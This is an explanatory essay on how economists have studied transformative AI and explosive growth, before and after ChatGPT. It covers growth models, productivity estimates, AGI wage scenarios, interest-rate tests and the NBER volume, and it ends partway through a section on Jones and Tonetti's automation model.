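# How economists' engagement with transformative AI changed after ChatGPT

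## What economists said about transformative AI before ChatGPT

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, few economists had written about TAI, and most of those who had considered very fast AI-driven growth doubted it. Since then, TAI has been the subject of papers, workshops, a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, a large American network of academic economists), and a public statement signed by sixteen Nobel laureates in July 2026. It is harder to establish whether opinions have changed as much as attention has, because economists can study a scenario they think is unlikely, and even those who think it likely may not expect it to produce much growth.

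Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, wrote in 1965 that computers would in his own time be able to do anything a man can do. Yet he expected only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who recounts this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), thinks the two beliefs are hard to reconcile, because productivity would probably accelerate a great deal if computers could do everything people do. Much of what economists wrote about transformative AI before ChatGPT bears on whether that inference holds.

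### The terms

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, proposed the definition of transformative AI (TAI) in 2016. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda from late 2024 by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, restates it as AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger, over a much shorter period. TAI is defined by its effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially any intellectual task a human can. A system well short of AGI might therefore be transformative, and AGI might not be if regulators kept it out of most workplaces.

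Economists wanted a definition of transformative AI that they could measure. They usually measure technical progress by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by the same three economists, defines transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its normal pace, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). By Nordhaus's figures, American TFP grew by 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014, so on that baseline the threshold is around 3% to 5% a year.

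Explosive growth is a much higher bar than TAI in the economists' sense. It is commonly defined as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30%, the world economy would double every two to three years. Someone can therefore expect TAI and still find explosive growth absurd.

### Tasks and weak links

The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017 and published the resulting volume in 2019. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that most of the volume dealt with narrow AI, meaning systems that excel at one job. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones looked further ahead in their conference paper, "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth". They used a task-based model, which treats production as many tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation moves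 tasks from people to machines.

What this does to growth depends on how well abundant tasks can make up for scarce ones. Take an economy with two equally weighted tasks, where A and B are the amounts done of each:

output = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

Suppose machines do the first task and people do the second, and B stays at 1. When A is also 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output to 1.33, raising it to 10 gives 1.82, and raising it to 100 gives 1.98. Output never passes 2, however large A becomes. The human task is called a weak link, or bottleneck, because it limits total output however well the machines do their part.

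As the automated task becomes more plentiful, it gets cheaper, and at A = 10 its share of all spending has fallen from half to about 9%. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of an economy's spending.

If machines do both tasks, output no longer has a ceiling. If A and B are both 10, output is 10, and if both are 100, output is 100. Since people can invest output in more machines, growth can sustain itself. But in the model of Aghion and his co-authors, automating a fixed set of tasks boosts growth only temporarily. Faster growth lasts only if machines keep taking over more tasks or take over all of them.

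AI that produces ideas offers another way past the limit. When A is very large, output is close to 2B, so in the long run the economy grows at the same rate as B. An AI that invents better tools and methods for the people doing the second task raises B without replacing anybody. But research also consists of tasks, so if discovery needs slow physical experiments, the same formula applies and those experiments limit research output.

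### Nordhaus's search for signs in the data

Nordhaus asked whether American statistics showed signs of an approaching take-off in economic growth. He used the word "Singularity" for the point at which growth passes 20% a year. He circulated a first draft in 2015 and later published the journal version, Nordhaus (2021).

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. Its outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, computers take a growing share of production and growth accelerates without limit, but if it is below 1, further improvements in computers eventually make no difference. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital whose productivity improves by 10% a year. Growth became extremely fast after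 about 70 years, and wages rose steeply even as labour's share of income fell towards zero.

In the 2017 revision he derived six signs that should precede such a take-off and looked for each.

| Expected sign | What the American data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1, with no reliable difference from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was far lower after 1970 | Negative |
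| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital outgrows output at a quickening pace | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly, then levelled off | Negative |
| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | Rising, although the share of computer hardware fell | Positive, but more than a century away |
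| Hidden gains from computing surface as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad speed-up up to 2014 | Negative |

Three tests failed, one was ambiguous and two passed weakly. Consumer spending data were no more encouraging. Across 89 categories of goods and services since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which again fits Baumol's pattern. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity "is not near".

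His conclusion is sound for the period he examined but weaker as a forecast. He got the two distant dates by extending slow trends in a straight line, an exercise he called primitive, and in his simulation, decades pass before anything dramatic happens. His data also end in 2014, so they cannot reflect a technology that did not yet exist.

### A catalogue of models and a 10% chance

By 2020 there were enough theoretical models to survey. Trammell and Korinek (2020) placed them in a common framework in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Rich countries have long had fairly steady growth in output per person and a fairly steady share of income going to labour. Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it breaks at least one of these patterns. In many of the models, AI raises growth by letting capital replace labour more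 easily, while in others it changes how people discover ideas or how much they save. The 2020 version explained basic economic concepts for technical readers from other fields. They released the review as an NBER paper in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had defined transformative AI as AI that drives world economic growth of 20% to 30% a year, and put the chance of it at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (June 2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher there, examined whether economics gave strong reasons to reject such probabilities and concluded that it did not.

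Davidson based his case partly on history. World economic growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, although the early figures are very uncertain. One explanation is a feedback loop in which new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems that do research could restore it, since better ideas would pay for more AI systems. Davidson also found that standard growth models often predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers.

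A mathematical appendix by Guilhermo Costa shows how much easier it is for growth to keep accelerating if machines replace people in production as well as research. In the model, β measures how strongly extra machines speed up research, η how strongly new technology raises output, and φ how far past discoveries help with new ones. If machines replace people only in research, growth keeps accelerating when βη > 1 − φ. If they replace people in both, the condition relaxes to βη > (1 − φ)(1 − α), where α is the weight of machines and labour in production and the remainder belongs to fixed inputs such as land. If φ = 0 and η = 1, β must exceed 1 in the research-only case, so doubling the machines has to more than double the pace of discovery. If production is automated too and α is 0.9, β need only exceed 0.1.

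In a shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He multiplied a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time by a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. He also saw at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only every 50 years or so. He accepted Nordhaus's tests as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years, but thought they provided little evidence about later decades.

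Growth specialists' forecasts were far from even this cautious figure. In the fullest survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average under 5% a year to 2100, and the mean forecast was 2.1%. But the organisers showed respondents only twentieth-century growth figures, did not mention AI and did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. Respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

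### Jones's objections

Several economists commented on Davidson's drafts, including Korinek, Charles Jones and Benjamin Jones. Benjamin Jones praised the report's balance but thought 30% growth very unlikely, and declined to give a probability.

Jones distrusted Davidson's argument from history, which was that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and might do so again. He pointed out that the ratio depends on an ancient growth rate nobody knows well. If growth started at 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it started at zero, the rise was infinite. History reliably shows only that growth once rose by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed and said he would rely less on the ratio, but added that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to rule out the 3% growth that later came.

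Jones also calculated that 25 years of 30% annual growth would make people roughly 1,000 times richer (exact compounding gives about 700), whereas all of history had so far raised American incomes to about 100 times the starvation threshold. Jones argued that airports, factories and skills would become obsolete almost as soon as they were in place, and that their owners would resist. Davidson answered that AI could supply expert advice in medicine, law or engineering without much new infrastructure, and that a region that allowed full automation would soon outgrow the rest.

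Jones thought bottlenecks mattered most. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of per cent because its products became so cheap. Computing power per dollar had improved by more than 30% a year for decades without raising growth in the wider economy. Driverless cars would save labour, but adding more of them would not make trips across town any faster.

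Both men calculated this limit. Jones found that if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of two-thirds, found that output would quadruple. The two-task example above uses an elasticity of one-half and gives a doubling; in the same formula, Jones's figure requires an elasticity of about 0.37. A good part of their disagreement is therefore about the value of the elasticity, which is uncertain. Neither limit permits endless explosive growth, but Davidson's leaves room for a little over five years of growth at 30% a year. Jones allowed that a burst of perhaps a decade was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, which would multiply incomes 250 billion times over a century.

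Davidson kept his estimate. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but admitted he had spent very little time on the question. In a later forum comment, he acknowledged that two reviewers, including Jones, thought explosive growth was much less likely than he did.

### Was it dismissal?

Little of this record is dismissal. The closest to open rejection is Nordhaus's remark that empirical growth economists had not taken the prospect of unbounded growth seriously. Their reasons were that productivity was not accelerating and that the equations that produced unbounded growth left out diminishing returns to research. They were objecting to a family of growth models, whether or not those models included AI.

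Economists more often ignored transformative AI than rejected it. Nordhaus found plenty of economic writing about robots but "remarkably little" about a Singularity, and the automation models he listed did not produce one. The growth survey's organisers also never raised AI. If someone has not considered a scenario, their low forecast is weak evidence that they would reject it.

Nordhaus, Aghion and his co-authors, and Jones in his review took explosive growth from AI seriously enough to model it, stated the conditions it would require, and doubted that those conditions would hold. Most of the arguments economists had against explosive growth in 2022 came from this work.

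At the 2017 NBER conference, Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, called the brain a computer made of meat and said "there is no magic there". He thought computers would eventually do nearly everything people can, including judging emotions and showing something like wisdom. The remarks that Agrawal and colleagues reproduce are about what machines could become able to do, and include no date or growth rate. Agrawal read them aloud at the NBER's 2025 conference on transformative AI.

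## The papers of 2023 and 2024: small productivity estimates and AGI scenarios

After ChatGPT, economists wrote about two questions that are easy to confuse: how much AI similar to existing systems will add to productivity over about ten years, and what would happen to output and wages if AI could do all the work people do. An economist can give a small figure for the first and a very large one for the second without contradiction. Anton Korinek published on both within ten months.

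### An early optimistic estimate

Six months after ChatGPT's release, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) published one of the first estimates of generative AI's effect on productivity, in *Machines of mind*. They drew on early trials in which call-centre staff with an AI assistant became 14% more productive and some programmers and writers worked about twice as fast. They assumed that generative AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive over a decade or two. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, they used Hulten's theorem, multiplying the gain in an activity by its share of the economy. Cognitive work makes up about 60% of value added, so the overall gain is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%.

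They thought a second effect, faster innovation, would matter more in the end. Cognitive workers also invent things and spread new methods, so making them more productive should raise the growth rate itself. In their illustration, productivity grows by 1.5% a year without AI, which makes output about a third larger after 20 years. With the 18% gain, output is nearly 60% larger, and an extra percentage point of yearly growth from faster innovation brings it to nearly double its starting level.

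The extra percentage point of growth is the weakest part. By the rule they give elsewhere in the article, making the workers behind innovation 20% more productive raises the growth rate by a fifth. Raising growth from 1.5% to 2.5% would therefore require those workers to become about 67% more productive, more than twice the gain assumed for cognitive workers in general.

Two of the three have since been more cautious. In the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, Brynjolfsson (2023) described low productivity growth as the result of taking the path of least resistance. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the existing growth trend already includes the fading benefits of earlier computing, and that generative AI has to exceed those benefits before growth speeds up at all.

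### Acemoglu's calculation

In April 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize later that year, applied the same theorem and estimated a gain about 25 times smaller. His calculation, published in a journal as Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, has four inputs.

Acemoglu began with the tasks that AI could affect, which Eloundou and colleagues had put at about 20% of the economy. He then asked what share of those tasks firms would find profitable to automate within ten years. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated 23% for computer vision tasks, and Acemoglu applied that figure to AI generally. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6% of tasks.

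For the saving on each task he averaged two experiments, one in which writers became 40% more productive and one in which call-centre staff gained 14%. That gives a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour accounts for about 57% of the cost of exposed tasks, so the total cost falls by about 15%. The gain in TFP over ten years is then

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

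The April 2024 draft of Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* puts the figure at 0.71%, according to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a table of such estimates by Cunningham (2025). The NBER version has 0.66%. Acemoglu considered even this too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Allowing for the many other tasks that depend on context lowered the draft's estimate to below 0.53%.

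MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's published estimate as a larger figure, a 1.1% to 1.6% rise in GDP over ten years. GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity also attracts investment. Acemoglu stayed close to his 2024 position after publication, although he later signed the July 2026 statement.

### The same formula with other inputs

If AI affects 50% of tasks and firms find it profitable to automate 80% of those, the gain over ten years, with the same savings, is 6.2%, nearly nine times Acemoglu's figure. The 80% has some basis, since automation reaches about that share within a decade in Svanberg and colleagues' fastest scenario, in which costs halve every year.

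Aghion, who co-wrote the task-based growth model from the 2017 conference, made a similar substitution with Simon Bunel two months after Acemoglu's draft. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) kept the formula and changed three of its four inputs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Rerun above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 80% |
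| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| TFP gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.6 |

Their best argument is that the 23% in the second row reflects what was profitable at the prices of the time, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper. They cite evidence that computing costs had been falling by 22% a year. At that rate, about half of exposed tasks would become profitable within ten years. For the third row, they included an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had set aside because its task was too narrow.

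The first row has the largest effect, tripling the result, but it is also the least certain. The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who measured exposure by the abilities that jobs require and did not weight tasks by their share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assumed that weighting the tasks would change the figure little. Using the lowest and highest values of every input, they got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom.

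Aghion and Bunel also used past technologies to estimate how much AI could raise productivity growth. The increase is 1.3 percentage points a year if AI has the same effect as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it has the same effect as computing did in the United States in the late 1990s. Under both this method and their other one, the boost ends once firms have finished adopting AI. They left out AI's contribution to new ideas, which could raise growth permanently, and the power of a few large firms over data and computing, which could slow it. They repeated their estimates in a later newspaper article.

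Even with the first two inputs at their maximum, this formula cannot give growth high enough to count as transformative AI in the economists' sense. If AI affected every task and automation were always profitable, Acemoglu's savings would give a TFP gain of 15% in ten years, or about 1.4 points a year. Adding normal growth of 1% brings the total to 2.4% a year, which is below even the lower threshold of 3%. The limit comes from the saving per task, which researchers measured by giving workers the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 and 2023, and a system that did the whole job would save far more than 27%.

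The formula also leaves out new products and research done by machines, so it misses some large gains. Acemoglu did discuss new tasks, but warned that some of them could have negative social value. The formula would overstate other large gains, because Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. In the two-task economy described earlier, the theorem predicts that a 10% improvement in the machines' task will raise output by 5%, close to the true figure of 4.8%. For a tenfold improvement, it predicts that output will more than triple, but the weak link limits the increase to 82%.

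Economists still kept using this kind of task accounting. Haskel and Corrado call it the prevailing method and cite results from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of yearly labour productivity growth. In 2024 Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD expected AI to add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. They raised the upper figure to 0.9 points in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which builds up the total from 65 industries.

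Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, used investment data instead of task estimates. Five American technology firms spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022 and were forecast to spend about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter found that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold for this spending, and its projected growth in 2027, to break even. That rise would add 5 percentage points to GDP growth in total by 2030, even without a further breakthrough. This is far above Acemoglu's figure, but it measures what firms must expect to gain, and firms have overinvested in new technologies before.

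### If AI could do all work

Korinek and Suh took up the second question in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (March 2024). They divided work into very small tasks and ranked them by complexity, meaning the computing power a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground, which people find easy, takes far more computing power than adding up a spreadsheet.

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can at any moment do every task below some threshold of complexity, and the threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has done. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, the threshold eventually passes it and machines can do every task. If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios.

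| Scenario | Automation | Growth in output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | About 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do all tasks after 20 years | 18% a year in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do all tasks after 5 years | The same take-off, but earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
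| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Slower once the initial burst has passed | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The dates are assumptions taken from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

The 18% also follows from assumptions, and the arithmetic is short. Once machines can do everything, long-run growth is

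growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η

Here A is the yearly output from one unit of capital, ρ is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and η is how strongly people want their consumption to stay steady over time. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, ρ at 0.04, δ at 0.1 and η at 2, which gives growth of 18% a year. If A were 0.3 instead, growth would be 8%. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed productivity of capital, and even 18% falls short of explosive growth.

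Wages rise and then fall because automation affects them in two ways. When machines take over a task, people can concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, and each hour of that work becomes more valuable because the machines' output is plentiful. But as those tasks run out, more people crowd into those that remain, and an extra hour of work adds less.

With the model's starting values and capital held at 4.6 units per worker, the wage rises and then falls sharply as automation spreads. It is 0.5 with no automation, 1.35 when machines can do half of all tasks, and about 1.42 at its peak, when they can do 58%. At 80% it has fallen to 0.62. From 82% onwards, there is too little human-only work to occupy everyone, so some people do the same tasks as machines and everyone earns what a unit of capital earns, which is 0.5.

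Korinek and Suh's simulated economy starts with 61% of tasks automated, just past that peak. Wages can rise from there only if investment adds machines quickly enough to keep labour scarce relative to them, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. In the AGI scenarios, automation outpaces capital accumulation and the wage falls 64%, from about 1.40 at the start to 0.5. Cunningham's table lists a fall of about 85% for the baseline scenario, but that figure comes from a separate illustration in which the economy has ten times as much capital as labour.

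The collapse does not last if machines also automate research. A then keeps rising and wages rise with it, even though workers earn no more than machines do. With enough automation, output in this version of the model becomes infinite in finite time. Scarce minerals or land push wages down. When a fixed resource has a weight of 10% in production, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour loses its scarcity after about 25. Korinek and Suh expected both forces to operate but did not model them together, so they did not determine where wages would end up.

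They also considered holding automation back, for instance by reserving jobs such as priest or judge for people. Slower automation would keep wages growing but would eventually mean losing almost all of the output that full automation would allow. Korinek restated the four scenarios that September in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), with wages following the same course.

### Testing market expectations with interest rates

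None of these calculations gives a probability that TAI will arrive. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used long-term interest rates to infer investors' expectations about its arrival. They first presented this approach in an online forum post, using data up to the end of 2022, and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. If everyone expects this, lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. Expecting human extinction has the same effect, since nobody would be around to use the savings. The test therefore covers both good and catastrophic outcomes, whereas share prices might rise in one case and fall in the other. The standard formula is

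r = ρ + θg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people discount the future, including the risk of death, g is expected growth, and θ is how much people want to smooth their consumption. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

Actual rates were far lower. After inflation, the American 30-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year bond at −2.4% in 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that either TAI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. The 2023 paper added evidence, including survey forecasts from 89 countries, that higher growth expectations go with higher rates. It ended more modestly than the post, recommending that people monitor interest rates.

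One objection, raised in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that AI might bring new and much better products, not just more of the same goods. A dollar might then be worth more to people later than it is now, and they would save more. Chow and colleagues had already included models with new goods among the extensions in their paper, and held that the link between growth and interest rates applies across a broad range of models. They answered the worry that only a few people would get rich by arguing that wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting most of the economy.

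Uncertainty about the boom is a harder problem because it pushes interest rates down. A safe bond pays the same whether or not the boom comes, and people value that payment most if it does not, so the more uncertain the boom, the more they want such bonds. Chow and colleagues acknowledged this but answered that the rate still reflects expected growth, once each outcome is weighted by how much an extra dollar would be worth in it. They calculated that Cotra's probabilities for TAI would still imply much higher rates than those of 2022.

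However, the size of that weighting matters a great deal. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but the risk around it is so great that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Under the simple formula with θ at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 7% would raise the interest rate by five percentage points. The American 30-year rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% that December, so a half-point rise caused by AI would be very hard to pick out.

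## The workshops, the NBER volume and the 2026 statement

In March 2024, the month Korinek and Suh released their AGI scenarios, economists met at Asilomar, California, for a workshop on the economics of transformative AI. Over the next two years the subject gained a research agenda, a graduate course, an NBER volume and a public statement. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto led most of this work.

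Brynjolfsson and colleagues drafted the agenda later in 2024, with funding from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. It listed sixteen questions, ranging from what will limit growth to how people will find meaning if machines solve the economic problem. To show urgency, they cited forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, rather than from economists. The platform's median predicted date for a general AI system had moved from 2062 to 2032 in about four years. In the 2025 NBER version, they organised the subject into nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics, information, safety, well-being and the transition itself.

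### An instruction to suspend disbelief

The NBER held its workshop on transformative AI at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025, with funding from the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft, according to the NBER programme. Brynjolfsson opened it by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI existed and work out what it would do to their own area of economics. One description he offered of such AI was the "country of geniuses in a data center" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei meant millions of AI systems at least as capable as the best human minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

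The sixteen papers written on these instructions show that economists were paying attention to transformative AI. They are weak evidence that those economists thought it likely, because someone who gives it a 2% chance could write the same paper as someone who gives it 80%. Still, few people would spend time on a scenario they thought impossible. The organisers' own expectations are clearer. In their introduction to the volume, Agrawal and colleagues place the world at the threshold of perhaps the largest economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution, though they justify the exercise more cautiously, as the study of a "non-zero probability scenario".

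Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argue that countries that import AI could lose jobs and pay monopoly prices for the technology. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig ask whether AI could make central planning more efficient than markets. The papers by Pascual Restrepo and Benjamin Jones deal most directly with wages and growth, and they reach rather different conclusions.

### Restrepo on wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo asks what people would earn if computers could do every kind of work. He assumes that computers can do any task, including physical and social work, with some finite amount of computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

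He calls work a bottleneck if growth cannot continue without more of it, and gives food, energy, science and public order as likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary. Agrawal and colleagues call the same two categories "essential" and "accessory". Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, because a fixed supply of human labour would otherwise hold back everything else. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

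If all work is essential, long-run output is

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replace all its workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. In most growth models, extra machines make each worker more valuable. Here they only add to the total. Someone whose work would take five units of compute to replace earns 5A, however rich the economy becomes. People in supplementary jobs that machines have not taken earn less than the cost of replacing them, since firms would otherwise automate those jobs too.

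Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which tends to zero as compute grows, though this could take a long time. Restrepo puts existing compute at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all existing machines. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain has, machine compute would need to grow 80,000-fold before labour's share fell to half. Compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that pace, labour's share would take about 44 years to fall to half, or 62 at the higher figure for the brain. More efficient algorithms or faster investment would shorten that time.

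Output in this model grows as fast as compute does. If computers do the research as well, then

growth in output = growth in compute × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With compute growing at 10% a year and β at 2, output grows at 15%. There is no runaway acceleration, but only because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Korinek and Suh let output pay for more machines, and in their version with automated research, output becomes infinite in finite time.

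Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than they were before automation. Suppose a few of them set up a zone without AGI, produced everything the old way and earned the old wage. If the wider economy is efficient, their move cannot raise total output, so they must have been earning at least that much before they left.

Restrepo's discussants at the workshop were much less sure. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, pointed out that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas workers today live in a partly automated economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation leaves wages no lower than before any automation, as Restrepo argues, but far below their level in the partly automated economy where the simulation begins. Restrepo also assumes that workers receive the value of what they produce, and the discussants doubted that this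 would last if the owners of AI firms gained overwhelming political power.

Their other main objection was to the assumption of an endless supply of compute. The performance of microprocessors per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips, which run most AI, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. The discussants also doubted that extra compute would improve AI's abilities enough, citing the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI score was then 16% and the human average was 62%. Later models have scored far above 16%, which weakens this example but not the argument about the cost of compute.

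They thought Restrepo had assumed more than he needed to on one point. Nobody would pay to watch computers replace athletes, but growth can continue without automating sport. AI only has to do some set of tasks that are enough on their own to sustain growth.

The transition to this economy affects workers as much as the economy itself does. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, and wages adjust gradually. If algorithms are the constraint, firms can suddenly automate a task that machines could not do before. Workers whose skills are still needed then earn large wage premiums, which disappear once machines can do the last of their tasks. Thompson and colleagues expected a mixture of the two.

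### Bottlenecks in research

When Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report, he thought bottlenecks made explosive growth very unlikely. His *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the idea of bottlenecks to research itself, the activity most likely to provide a way around them.

He models a laboratory with a fixed budget. Its rate of progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how good they are at them, and how far slow tasks hold back the rest. For the last of these his main examples use an elasticity of one-half, as in the two-task economy described earlier. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at their tasks, and AI also took over a fraction *a* of the tasks that people do now, progress would speed up by a factor of

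2.25 / (1 − a)²

| Human research tasks taken over by AI | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In the first row, infinite intelligence applied only to the tasks machines already do would speed up research by a factor of just 2.25. Even that is generous, because much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, telescopes and particle accelerators. If AI could improve only half of the non-labour tasks, the limit would be 1.44. Part of the gain also comes from hiring, because once machine work costs nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people and employ 50% more of them. Jones takes wages as given, which is reasonable for one laboratory. If all laboratories did this at once and the number of researchers stayed fixed, the factor would fall from 2.25 to 1.5.

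Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times faster, a threshold the volume's editors suggested. By the formula, AI would have to take over about 53% of human research tasks, and do them perfectly, to produce that speed-up. A speed-up of three to five times, the range the editors' agenda uses for productivity growth, would require only 13% to 33%. Faster research would not necessarily speed up the economy by the same amount. Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks limit each field of research and slow fields then limit overall productivity.

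His evidence for strong bottlenecks is suggestive. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor earlier estimated the elasticity across hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about one-half, but they measured how people in a team combine, not how people combine with machines. He also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, while doing it by hand would take him a lifetime, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. His discussant, Bronwyn Hall, made a similar point about particle physics. By Jones's account, she said that computing transformed some of the field's central tasks while people kept doing a high share of the important work, partly because new tools can create new tasks for them.

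Jones allows that superintelligence could enormously multiply progress in pure mathematics and software, where thinking makes up nearly all of the work. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments and might speed up only modestly. He also warns against treating anything short of a tenfold acceleration as a disappointment. Raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would multiply living standards about 50-fold over 150 years.

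### Measuring the weak links

Charles Jones, who wrote the 2017 growth model with Aghion and Benjamin Jones, returned to the question with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they estimated how much of past American growth came from automation and then projected the process forward.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes only afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their findings. If wages and the cost of capital stay the same, a machine improving 3 points faster does about a third more work than the worker for the same money after ten years.

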